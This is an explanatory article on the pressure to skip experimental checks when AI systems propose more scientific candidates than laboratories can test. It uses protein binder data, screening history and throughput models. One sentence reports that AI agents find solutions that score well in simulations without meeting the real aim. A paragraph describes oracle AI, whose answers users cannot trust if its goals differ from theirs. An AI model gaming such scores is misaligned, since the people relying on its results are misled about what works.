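# Pressure to skip experimental checks when AI proposes more than laboratories can test

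## How experiments check AI answers

Scientists increasingly use AI systems to propose things for laboratories to try, such as a molecule that might block a virus or an explanation of how a bacterium resists a drug. A *candidate* is a specific suggestion, from an AI or a person, that nobody has yet tested. An AI system can produce hundreds of candidates in a day or two. In most of science, finding out which ones are right still means making something and measuring it, which laboratories cannot do as quickly. An organisation with more candidates than it can test therefore comes under pressure to skip the test.

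An experiment provides *verification*, which means checking an answer by a procedure whose result does not depend on trusting the answer's source. For example, a thermometer gives the same reading whether a novice or an expert predicted the temperature.

### One candidate, from proposal to second laboratory

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) records such checking in unusual detail. Two Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, designed binders, which are small proteins meant to stick to one chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding in this way. One design targeted RBX1, a human protein that helps cells destroy proteins they no longer need.

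This candidate began as a string of letters, each standing for an amino acid. Claude had picked a target region of RBX1 and run publicly available design programs to generate proteins that might fit there, but this did not show that any of them would.

Claude then discarded designs that duplicated one another or resembled known proteins, and scored the rest with programs that predict how a design and its target fold together and how confident that prediction is. The scores helped, as 49% of the designs that Claude ranked first for their targets bound, compared with 27% of all designs. But they were little indication of which targets would have no successful designs. None of 90 designs bound a bacterial protein called MBP, though their scores were only slightly below those for a target where 54 of 90 bound. A filter of this kind removes candidates that a model scores poorly, so the model's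 errors affect which candidates are removed.

The next step is to make the protein. Adaptyv, a contract laboratory in Lausanne, converts the letters of a design into a DNA sequence, assembles the DNA piece by piece, and adds it to a cell-free mixture of the machinery that living cells use to build proteins. Synthesis eliminates designs that look fine on a computer but can't be produced in the laboratory. Of the 1,296 designs for which Adaptyv returned a result, 61 yielded no usable protein.

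An *assay* is a laboratory procedure that measures one stated property of a sample, in this case binding. Adaptyv fixed copies of the design to a sensor and washed RBX1 over them at five increasing concentrations. The sensor's signal rises as RBX1 binds and falls as it detaches. From this signal, the laboratory calculates the concentration at which half the copies hold an RBX1 molecule, so a lower figure means tighter binding. The figure was 3.9 nanomolar for the RBX1 design and 45 nanomolar for the winner of an earlier open competition for RBX1 binders, which was remade and measured on the same plate.

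A candidate that passes an assay is a *hit*, and the *hit rate* is the share of tested candidates that pass. Claude's hit rate was 27% (354 of 1,320 candidates). Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15% as the usual rate for such campaigns.

Laboratories run controls because a pass or a fail can be misleading on its own. The failure against MBP is believable because a protein already known to bind MBP did bind on Adaptyv's plates. A different target clumped together and stuck to the sensors, so 120 designs got no result. One design appeared to bind a Nipah virus protein, but it gave the same signal with an unrelated protein that it was not expected to bind. That design was a *false positive*, a candidate that passes a filter or assay but lacks the wanted property.

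The damage from false positives depends on the *base rate*, the share of all candidates that have the property before any filtering. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidates bind, a base rate of 1%, and that an assay passes 90% of the binders and 5% of the rest. It will pass 90 real binders and 495 false ones, so about 85% of the hits are wrong. If a filter first produces a pool in which one candidate in four binds, about 86% of the same assay's hits are right. Filtering saves laboratory time and also makes each hit more likely to be right.

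Repeating the measurement guards against accidents such as a badly filled well. Adaptyv's two runs of the RBX1 design gave 4.1 and 3.7 nanomolar. But a repeat on the same instrument cannot expose an error that both runs share, so a second group has to redo the experiment using a different method. Twist Bioscience grew the design in human cells instead of a cell-free mixture and attached it to the sensor differently, using an added antibody fragment. Twist measured 8.4 nanomolar against RBX1 in complex with a natural partner, and saw no response to the unrelated control protein. The two companies' results agreed for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Some of the disagreements exposed false positives. In one case, Adaptyv had reported a weak binder from a signal with the wrong shape, and Twist found no binding.

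In *independent verification*, the people or systems that run and interpret the test have no stake in the answer and share no source of error with the answerer. The binder study comes close to this standard, since neither laboratory saw the other's data or knew which model had produced a sequence. But Anthropic commissioned both laboratories, and it wrote the rule for combining their results after both had reported. That matters little to the headline number, since Adaptyv's own classification gives 336 binders and the combined rule gives 354, and Anthropic released the data for others to recompute.

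Two laboratories established that the RBX1 design binds, but nobody tested whether it does anything useful once bound or determined its actual structure. Adaptyv says that a medicine would then have to be tested for whether manufacturers can make it in a stable form, whether it has the intended effect in living cells, and eventually whether it is safe and effective in patients. *Predictive validity* is how well the result of a test or model tracks the outcome that finally matters. A binding assay would have high predictive validity for medicine if tight binders usually went on to help patients. Such a drug generally has to bind to work, but many drugs that bind could still fail at the later stages.

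### Proofs and proteins

Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, don't need a laboratory check. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in reporting a set of AI proofs, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, putting the argument into Lean and verifying it took 17 hours, and anyone can rerun the check. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

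Researchers used an AI system to assign precise chemical functions to 453 *E. coli* proteins whose roles were unknown, and tested three of those predictions in the test tube. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked all 453 by hand against databases and published papers. They classed 136 as correct but not new, and found that the system mostly failed where a prediction would have been new. Some predictions assigned a protein a job that another protein was already known to do alone.

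Reading the literature could expose those errors, but it could not show that a new prediction was right. To test a prediction, a biochemist has to make the protein, mix it with the substance it supposedly acts on, and look for the product. But as de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues note, a protein that can carry out a reaction in a tube may not have that job inside the cell. The assay therefore answers a narrower question than the one the biologist asked, whereas the Lean kernel checks the exact statement it is given. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between candidates in mathematics and program search, which cost almost nothing to verify, and biomedical candidates, for which each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

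### Why candidates became cheap and tests did not

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers, starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps using tools such as databases and code, have made conjectures plentiful and fairly cheap. Refutation still depends on physical work and institutions, so it is slow and expensive. The essay argues that the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines.

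In one of its cases, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two drugs based on the literature and long experience, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent, chose three. In assays on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. There were reasons for choosing all five, and it took the assays to rule out the ones that didn't work.

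Generating another thousand candidates takes more computing time, but computing gets cheaper for a given level of ability. Testing another thousand uses as much material and instrument time as testing the last thousand did, and cells grow no faster when more designs are waiting. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays the same unless somebody invests heavily in infrastructure. They think simulations can filter candidates but cannot replace experiments, because simulations are often crude approximations and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without meeting the real aim.

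Test costs can fall, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The price of reading a human genome, for example, has dropped by several orders of magnitude. But the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Generating good candidates also costs money. Anthropic allowed up to $50,000 of computing for a campaign that delivered 420 binder designs, or up to about $120 each. For a routine test such as binding, designing a candidate and testing it differ more in time than in money. The difference is far larger later in development, when the test is a clinical trial.

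A laboratory's pace can be measured by its *throughput*, the number of tests finished per unit of time, and its *latency*, how long one test takes from start to result. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports 1,260 designs made and tested in under three weeks. That is a throughput of more than 420 a week, with a latency of up to three weeks. More machines would raise the throughput but do little to shorten the wait for a single design, which still has to go through synthesis and then measurement.

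*Verification capacity* is the amount of verification, at a stated quality, that an organisation or society can carry out in a given time. The figure has to include the quality. For example, Twist measured each design at six concentrations of the target. Measuring at only one would allow more designs to be tested each week, but would let more false positives through. When candidates arrive faster than they can be tested, the untested ones form a *backlog*. A laboratory that receives 500 designs a week and can test 420 will have more than 4,000 waiting after a year.

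Google DeepMind builds these agents, invests in automated laboratories and asks governments to fund more testing facilities, so it stands to gain if people accept the essay's diagnosis. The essay also argues from cases and gives no measurements of backlogs. Other sources support its argument, however. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright of Imperial College London also sees the bottleneck moving from having ideas to verifying them, and adds that no single method of verification works for every field. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that more computing without enough experiments may just add to the hypotheses that nobody has tested properly.

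### Oracles, and what to do with too many answers

An older idea from AI safety also depends on checking. An *oracle* is an AI system restricted to answering questions, and people decide whether to act on its answers. It might name a compound to try against malaria, and a chemist would decide whether to make it. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper, analyses this arrangement as one way to limit the danger from an AI more capable than people. Its proponents hoped that an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from those of its users, according to *Superintelligence 15*, which summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Users of such an oracle cannot take its answers on trust, so they need to check them before acting.

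One option for an organisation with more answers than it can check is to rely on untested ones. Biologists already do this on a large scale. Most protein functions in UniProt, the field's most widely used database of them, are computational inferences. Estimates cited by de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues of the share of its proteins backed by experimental data range from under 0.5% to 15%.

An organisation can test a subset of the candidates, as Anthropic did when it ordered 30 designs per target from a much larger pool. The result then depends heavily on how well the organisation chooses.

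Another option is to automate the tests. The most ambitious version is the *self-driving laboratory*, in which software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Such a laboratory might make and measure 50 binders, then use the successes and failures to design the next 50. Adaptyv's robots were not a self-driving laboratory in the binder study, because no results went back to Claude for a second round. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in automated laboratories, though Google DeepMind acknowledges that these suit only some fields, are expensive to build, and still have to wait for cells to grow.

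## Verification throughput and what limits it

Suppose an AI system proposes p candidates a week and a laboratory can run c tests a week, one for each candidate. If p is larger than c, the laboratory tests a share c/p of the candidates, and its backlog grows by p − c every week. With 2,000 proposals and 200 tests a week, the laboratory tests 10% of the candidates and its backlog grows by 1,800 a week. After a year, 93,600 candidates are waiting. Clearing them would take nine more years, even if the AI system proposed nothing new.

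Doubling the laboratory's capacity hardly shortens the queue. At 400 tests a week, the laboratory tests 20% of the candidates, but 83,200 are still waiting after a year. To stop the backlog growing, the laboratory would need ten times its original capacity, or would have to keep that capacity and discard nine in ten candidates before testing.

A large backlog can be harmless, because an AI system can add a million poor candidates overnight and little is lost by leaving them untested. A more useful measure is the number of hits the laboratory finds each week, which is c multiplied by the hit rate. With 200 tests a week, a hit rate of 10% gives 20 hits and a hit rate of 27% gives 54. Better proposals, or a better choice of which ones to test, can raise output without new instruments. But even if every candidate tested were a hit, the laboratory would find only 200 a week.

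One test per candidate is also a generous assumption. If each candidate needs r tests, the laboratory can test only c/r candidates a week. Measuring everything in duplicate halves the number, and testing each additional property reduces it further. For example, researchers who want to try a drug in animals need to know that it binds the animal's version of the target as well as the human one. Anthropic reports that some of Claude's designs for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, bound the human, monkey and mouse versions. Testing a design against all three versions takes three assays. If the laboratory also ran each assay twice, 200 measurements a week would cover 33 candidates.

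### Amdahl's law

The backlog arithmetic describes a steady stream of candidates. For a single project, the relevant rule comes from computing. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. *Amdahl's law* puts this as a formula. If a stage takes up a share f of a project's time, and somebody makes that stage s times faster, then

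speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If finding candidates takes 10 weeks of a 50-week project, f is 0.2. An AI system that finds candidates ten times as fast as people cuts those 10 weeks to one, so the project takes 41 weeks and is 1.22 times as fast. Finding candidates instantly would cut the project to 40 weeks, making it 1.25 times as fast, which is the most that any improvement in finding candidates can achieve. Doubling the speed of only the other 40 weeks of work would help much more, cutting the project to 30 weeks and making it 1.67 times as fast.

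The law assumes that one stage follows another. A laboratory with many projects can overlap them by looking for the next project's candidates while it tests the current ones. If it can test for only one project at a time, it finishes a project every 40 weeks. Using AI to remove the first stage entirely would cut each project's latency by ten weeks, but it wouldn't change the laboratory's throughput.

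The law also assumes that the remaining stages take as long as before, so it can underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose the 40 weeks consist of four 10-week rounds of testing, because the candidates in the first three rounds usually fail. If an AI system proposes candidates good enough to succeed in the second round, testing takes 20 weeks instead of 40, even though each round takes as long as before.

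Fields differ a lot in how much of their work is physical. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and includes scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that research output in statistics and computer science would about double with current AI abilities, and would rise at most 15 to 16 times if AI automated every step that isn't physical. Under Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold gain is possible only if AI can remove about 94% of the work, which is conceivable in statistics but not in a field where people spend much of their time at the bench. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's study presents these numbers as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

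### Days of design and weeks of testing

Anthropic's protein-binder campaign, published in August 2026, provides real numbers for these formulas. The two Claude models each spent one 48-hour session designing binders for many targets at once. One of them, Mythos Preview, also worked on the targets one at a time in 24-hour sessions. Anthropic says designing binders for a single target has historically taken a specialist weeks or months. Adaptyv and Twist then spent weeks making and measuring the models' designs. They found 354 binders, which covered 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable data.

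Suppose that a specialist needs four weeks to design binders for one target, and that testing takes three weeks, about as long as Twist needed. The project then takes 49 days. With a 24-hour AI design session, it takes 22 days, which is 2.2 times as fast. Testing now takes up 21 of those 22 days, so a model that designed binders instantly would save only one more day.

The campaign also shows how easily design can outpace testing. In one 48-hour session, Claude delivered 420 designs, about as many as Twist tested in a week. Back-to-back sessions would have delivered 1,470 designs a week. Twist could have tested 29% of them, and the backlog would have grown by 1,050 a week. Anthropic avoided such a backlog by ordering only 30 designs per target.

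Checking everything twice took a lot of capacity. The two companies produced about 2,550 results to settle 1,320 designs. Two laboratories that can each test 420 designs a week can test 840 if they divide the work, but only 420 if both have to test every design.

The laboratories did, however, find more binders per test than is usual. According to Anthropic, the two largest public collections of such designs contain about 770 binders out of 5,700 designs, or one for every 7.4 designs. Claude's campaign produced one for every 3.7, or twice as many binders for the same number of tests. Amdahl's law does not account for this kind of gain. The comparison is loose because the collections cover different targets, and Anthropic mostly chose targets that protein designers already use as benchmarks. Results also varied widely between targets. Up to 90% of the designs bound for some targets, but none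 did for the bacterial protein MBP.

Binding is also among the quicker things to test. Adaptyv says its automated laboratory can return results in "a couple of weeks", and that a whole round of design and testing can cost a couple of thousand dollars. Adaptyv has a reason to describe the service favourably because it sells it, but the binder campaign took about that long. Few of the later tests a medicine must pass are as quick or as cheap.

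### What money can and cannot speed up

Money can fix some of the shortages that limit testing. A laboratory can buy a second instrument, hire technicians and order more reagents, the chemicals and biological materials that a test uses up. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities where they run experiments, and more facilities would help them directly. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for an automated laboratory that will make and test proteins designed by AI. The plan is to produce and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. That would be over 1,400 a week, more than three times the rate at which Twist tested Claude's binders.

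Money can also shorten the wait when a sample is in a queue. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude the raw instrument files from two measurements that a contract laboratory had made to confirm a chemical sample's identity and purity. The measurements take about three minutes and ten minutes, but the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Anthropic describes this delay as fairly normal, since chemists analyse molecules one at a time and other work comes up in between. Claude processed both files in under 25 minutes, and its results closely matched the laboratory's. The laboratory had also run a follow-up check on the third day, so the sample wasn't idle the whole time. But measurement took up very little of the four days, and more staff or better software could remove much of the rest.

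The time cells take to develop is a different kind of limit. To study ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, researchers take cells from patients and turn them into motor neurons. Pawlosky, a researcher quoted in R&D World, says this takes about three months and ageing the neurons takes another eight to twelve weeks, so drug tests on the aged neurons can't start until five or six months after the work began. A laboratory with ten times the money could grow ten times as many cultures at once and test ten times as many drugs, but it would still wait five or six months for its first result.

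The fixed duration of an experiment matters most when each round of tests depends on the last. A laboratory that starts fresh cells only after seeing the previous results can complete about two rounds a year. If finding a good drug takes six rounds, the search takes about three years, and testing more drugs in each round shortens it only if that reduces the number of rounds. Chemical reactions also take a fixed time, though often a much shorter one. Animal studies can take longer than cell tests. A study of whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice has to last as long as the mice do, usually two to three years.

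It is also harder to increase throughput for animal experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, has built AI systems that carry out research in virtual laboratories. He told Hall, in an interview for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that existing automation can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Robots can therefore add capacity fastest for tests that were already fairly quick.

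Researchers can sometimes replace a slow test with a faster one. Pawlosky mentions that laboratories may stress neurons to age them rather than wait for a patient's own cells to grow old. A laboratory could also look for an early sign of disease in a mouse instead of waiting for the mouse to die. But the faster test may have lower predictive validity, meaning that it tracks the real outcome less well. In that case, the laboratory has raised its throughput by accepting lower-quality verification.

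Institutions cause delays too. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics and animal approvals, data-sharing agreements, hiring, training and peer review. A larger budget may pay for more administrators, but a committee that meets once a month will still take weeks to approve a study. Unlike cell growth, these delays come from rules and habits that people could change.

### What scientists report about their own backlogs

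It is harder to find out how many laboratories are in this position. The best available figures come from a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group, surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. They combined the answers with data on about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

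About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and Sina adds that this was compared with three years earlier.

When the surveyed scientists named the main thing holding back their work, physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer, but accounted for only 24% of answers. The share was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. So the survey does not show that 44% of scientists are waiting for a laboratory. A bottleneck can also move to writing up results or getting them through peer review.

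Scientists also need to check AI output before taking it to a laboratory. Among those who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. (Gamble's 2026 interview with Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, gives the first figure as 88%.) THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports an average saving of just under seven hours a week among scientists who reported a net saving. A quarter of that is about an hour and three quarters.

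According to Gamble, scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of the time AI saved them on checking its outputs. Checking in these fields can mean running an experiment, so the time spent on it partly overlaps with the wait for the laboratory, and adding the two would count some time twice.

Sina reports that scientists put about a fifth of the time they save into running experiments and collecting data, which is nearly an hour and a half a week for the average scientist who saves time. This eases the staff shortage a little. More than 80% of respondents also said that their research output had risen over the past three years. Backlogs can still grow, because proposals can outnumber tests even when a laboratory is testing more than ever. Nearly half said that AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, with plenty of data and results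 that are easier to verify. Scientists who do this avoid part of the backlog but leave harder questions alone.

The 41% figure may be too high for scientists in general. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, and Hall warns that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. These users probably generate more hypotheses than their colleagues. A random sample of 637 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the error from recruiting an unrepresentative group could be much larger, and recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't reduce it.

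The survey answers also rely on memory. Few scientists count their untested hypotheses, and many have heard that AI is supposed to be creating a backlog, which may affect what they recall. A scientist whose list grew from five hypotheses to six counts the same as one whose list grew from five to 500. AI may not be the cause either, because a laboratory that lost funding or staff would also fall behind. The survey is reasonable evidence that growing backlogs are common among scientists who use AI, but weak evidence of how large the backlogs are or how much AI has contributed to them.

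Records of how scientists use AI don't rely on their memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. This supports the survey's finding that people don't simply accept what AI gives them. But some of these follow-ups are ordinary editing, and message logs don't record checks done at the bench.

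These records also show which stages AI is speeding up. In Liao and colleagues' data, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. In Anthropic's data, the leading uses of Claude were data analysis and writing, and PyTorchKR notes that scientists hardly used it for the tasks where AI is least capable, which include most physical work. In a survey of life sciences professionals by the Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit in the field, only 1% said that AI had value in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI's value*). If AI mainly speeds up the work before and after the experiment, the experiment will take up a growing share of each project's time.

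None of these studies measured the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that the team had not looked at this, but suspected that many were worth considering because scientists had bothered to list them. How much a backlog matters depends heavily on their quality. If one in four of the 93,600 candidates in the example at the start would pass a test, as Claude's binder designs did, the laboratory is missing more than 23,000 hits. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, it is missing about 94 and would need to run about a thousand tests to find each one.

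## High-throughput screening and combinatorial chemistry as a precedent

The drug industry has already had one sudden increase in drug candidates. In the 1990s, companies began making compounds in large numbers and testing them with robots, and many in the industry expected this to produce far more medicines. The slow, expensive tests later in development changed little.

### Making and testing compounds in bulk

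Chemists traditionally made one compound at a time. *Combinatorial chemistry* produces many at once by joining a small set of chemical building blocks in every possible combination. With 30 building blocks for each of three positions in a molecule, a chemist can make 27,000 compounds from 90 building blocks. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite an estimate that the technique increased the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

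In *high-throughput screening*, robots test such collections, which chemists call libraries. A company picks a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Robots put a little of the target into thousands of tiny wells in plastic plates and add a different compound to each well. A detector then looks for a signal, often a change in light, that shows whether the compound has affected the target. The cost of testing a library this way fell about tenfold after the mid-1990s.

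Technology Networks' *Navigating Drug Discovery With High-Throughput Screening* gives 100,000 compounds as a typical library, but large companies have far more. GlaxoSmithKline screened about 1.7 million compounds for drugs against *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, according to *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections*. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* reports that laboratories can now screen millions of chemicals in a few months. Even one million in three months is about 11,000 a day. Twist tested about 420 of Claude's protein designs in a week, but it had to make each protein first, whereas a screening robot uses compounds that are already in stock.

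Many large companies were so confident in the new approach that they closed their older programmes, which had searched for drugs in natural materials such as soil microbes. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* explains that managers thought natural products took too long to develop and that the old searches kept finding the same compounds. But those searches had produced most antibiotics. Nearly all antibiotics in use today date from the 1940s to the 1960s or derive from drugs of that period, according to *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013).

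### Seventy screens for new antibiotics

The best-documented results come from GlaxoSmithKline's search for antibiotics. In 1995 scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome, which let companies search all of a bacterium's genes for new targets. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) describes how the company evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns over seven years.

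According to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011), the company showed that 160 of the genes were essential to bacteria and screened its compounds against 70 of the corresponding targets. Only 16 of the 70 screens gave any hits, and five gave a *lead*, a compound promising enough for chemists to start improving. Karen Shaw of Cubist Pharmaceuticals told a workshop, summarised in the National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014), that chemists optimised two of the five leads and that neither reached human trials.

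Other companies did no better. Vallance (2014), in *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development*, reports that Pfizer got four leads from 62 screens. Vallance, then head of pharmaceutical research at GlaxoSmithKline, puts the industry's average success rate for leads at 80% across all diseases. At that rate, GlaxoSmithKline's 70 screens would have produced 56 leads.

Part of the trouble was that the screens were poor predictors of whether a compound would work as a drug. Most of GlaxoSmithKline's screens measured whether a compound blocked an isolated bacterial enzyme. A working drug also has to get inside the bacterium, and Lewis says that synthetic compounds that could do so proved hard to find. Shaw told the workshop that blocking an enzyme and killing the bacterium often don't go together, and that compounds that do kill bacteria often do so through an unrelated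 toxic effect.

The libraries were a separate problem, because companies had mostly filled them with compounds suited to other diseases. Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, notes that such collections favour physical and chemical properties that antibacterials don't usually have. *Antibacterial Discovery* describes the belief that the libraries contained antibiotic-like material as the fatal assumption. If a library contains almost no antibiotics, screening it faster won't find many more.

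### How many drugs came from combinatorial libraries

Newman and Cragg (2020), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, traced the origins of 1,881 drugs that regulators around the world approved between January 1981 and September 2019. They found only three that originated in combinatorial chemistry: sorafenib, a cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2005; ataluren, which the EU approved in 2014; and the cancer drug vemurafenib. Vemurafenib is a doubtful case because its developers used a variation on the method, building the drug up from small fragments. In their abstract, Newman and Cragg count it separately and describe one of the other two as a little speculative.

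The total of 1,881 makes this record look worse than it was, because it includes vaccines, large proteins and natural products, none of which a combinatorial library of small molecules could have supplied. Newman and Cragg also classify drugs only by where their structures originated. They say that combinatorial chemistry is unmatched at improving a compound known to work, and that chemists used it to optimise many recently approved drugs. Making thousands of compounds was therefore productive when chemists already had a good starting point, but mostly not when they were looking for one. Chemists have since moved towards small, focused libraries of roughly 100 to 3,000 compounds, often with features borrowed from natural products.

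### Compounds that fool the assay

A screen picks out any compound that produces the right signal, even if it does so for the wrong reason. A coloured compound can distort the light the detector measures. Others react with the target protein and disable it, or capture a metal ion the protein needs. In 2010 Baell and Holloway named such substances *pan-assay interference compounds*, or PAINS. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* explains that the members of each class of PAINS share a chemical substructure that makes them more likely to be hits in any assay. Software can search a library for these substructures, and *CustomKinFragLib* uses a list of 480 of them.

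*A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* reports a search for compounds that block an enzyme found in fungi. The researchers tested 225,703 compounds, and the software flagged 6% of them as possible PAINS. Among the 1,587 compounds that appeared active, it flagged 24%. Flagged compounds were therefore about five times as likely as the others to appear active. The more compounds a laboratory screens, the more of these suspect results it will collect, and *Activity artifacts in drug discovery and different facets of compound promiscuity* warns that researchers may not recognize a false result until late in a project, if at all.

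Throwing out every flagged compound would also be a mistake. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found the suspect structures in 12 medicines that doctors regard as essential, about 3% of those it examined. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* recommends testing the compound again with a different method, as Twist did for Claude's binders. This is a better remedy, though it costs more than running the software.

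### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues named the drug industry's long decline in productivity *Eroom's law*, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for every billion dollars the industry spent on research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall in total.

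Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that drug approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per approved drug grew.

Mass screening cannot have caused most of this decline. If productivity halved every nine years from 1950, it had already fallen about 22-fold by 1990, before companies had many screening robots. Scannell points out that *Nature* published an article as early as 1980 on what was slowing drug innovation. The evidence against mass screening is that productivity fell nearly fivefold more between 1990 and 2010, while companies made and tested far more compounds than earlier chemists could have.

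### Why a better test can be worth more than extra candidates

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how tools could improve so much while results got worse. It treats drug development as a series of filters. At the start there are A candidates that would eventually win approval and U that would not. Each filter passes some share of the good candidates, its true positive rate (TPR), and some share of the bad ones, its false positive rate (FPR). After laboratory discovery (D), preclinical tests such as animal studies (P) and clinical trials (C), the ratio of good to bad candidates is

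A/U × TPR_D/FPR_D × TPR_P/FPR_P × TPR_C/FPR_C

In the earlier base-rate example, the assay's rates of 90% and 5% improved the ratio 18 times, from 1:99 to 1:5.5.

The model then connects these rates to the quality of the test. Every candidate has a score Y on the test and a score R on the outcome that finally matters, such as regulatory approval. Both scores follow a bell curve. Predictive validity is the correlation between them, written ρ. If ρ is 1, the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and if ρ is 0, the laboratory might as well choose at random. The laboratory takes forward candidates that score at least y_t on the test, and a candidate is truly good if its R is at least r_t. The share of hits that are right is then

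P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t)

Throughput affects the result by allowing a stricter cutoff. A laboratory that can test 100 candidates for each one it takes forward can accept only the top 1%, those scoring at least 2.32 standard deviations above average. With 1,000 tests it can accept only the top 0.1%, and the cutoff rises to 3.09. Ten times as much testing therefore raises the cutoff by only 0.77 standard deviations, and the next tenfold increase raises it by less. Only part of a higher test score reflects higher quality, because a candidate's quality, R, is on average only ρ times its test score, Y.

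For example, suppose that 1% of candidates are truly good, that ρ is 0.4, and that a laboratory takes forward one candidate in 10,000. A candidate that just reaches the cutoff has about an 18% chance of being good. If the laboratory tests ten times as many candidates for each one it takes forward, the chance rises to 25%. If it instead tests the same number with a test that has a ρ of 0.5, the chance rises to 29%. To reach 29% with the original test, it would have to test more than 40 times as many candidates.

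Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern across much of the range that matters in early drug development. Raising ρ by 0.1 usually helps more than a tenfold increase in throughput, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold difference. Extra throughput achieves almost nothing when the test is very poor, but it helps a lot when the test is already good and good candidates are very rare.

One of their cases combines several tests. They assume that a tenth of the candidates are truly good and that each test passes the top tenth. For every good candidate it finds, a laboratory has to screen 14 with a single test whose correlation (ρ) is 0.9, 33 with two tests in a row and correlations of 0.7, and 70 with three tests and correlations of 0.6. The single test also gives a higher share of correct hits. Adding a test can even lower that share if the new test mostly repeats the first one and is a poor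 predictor of the final outcome.

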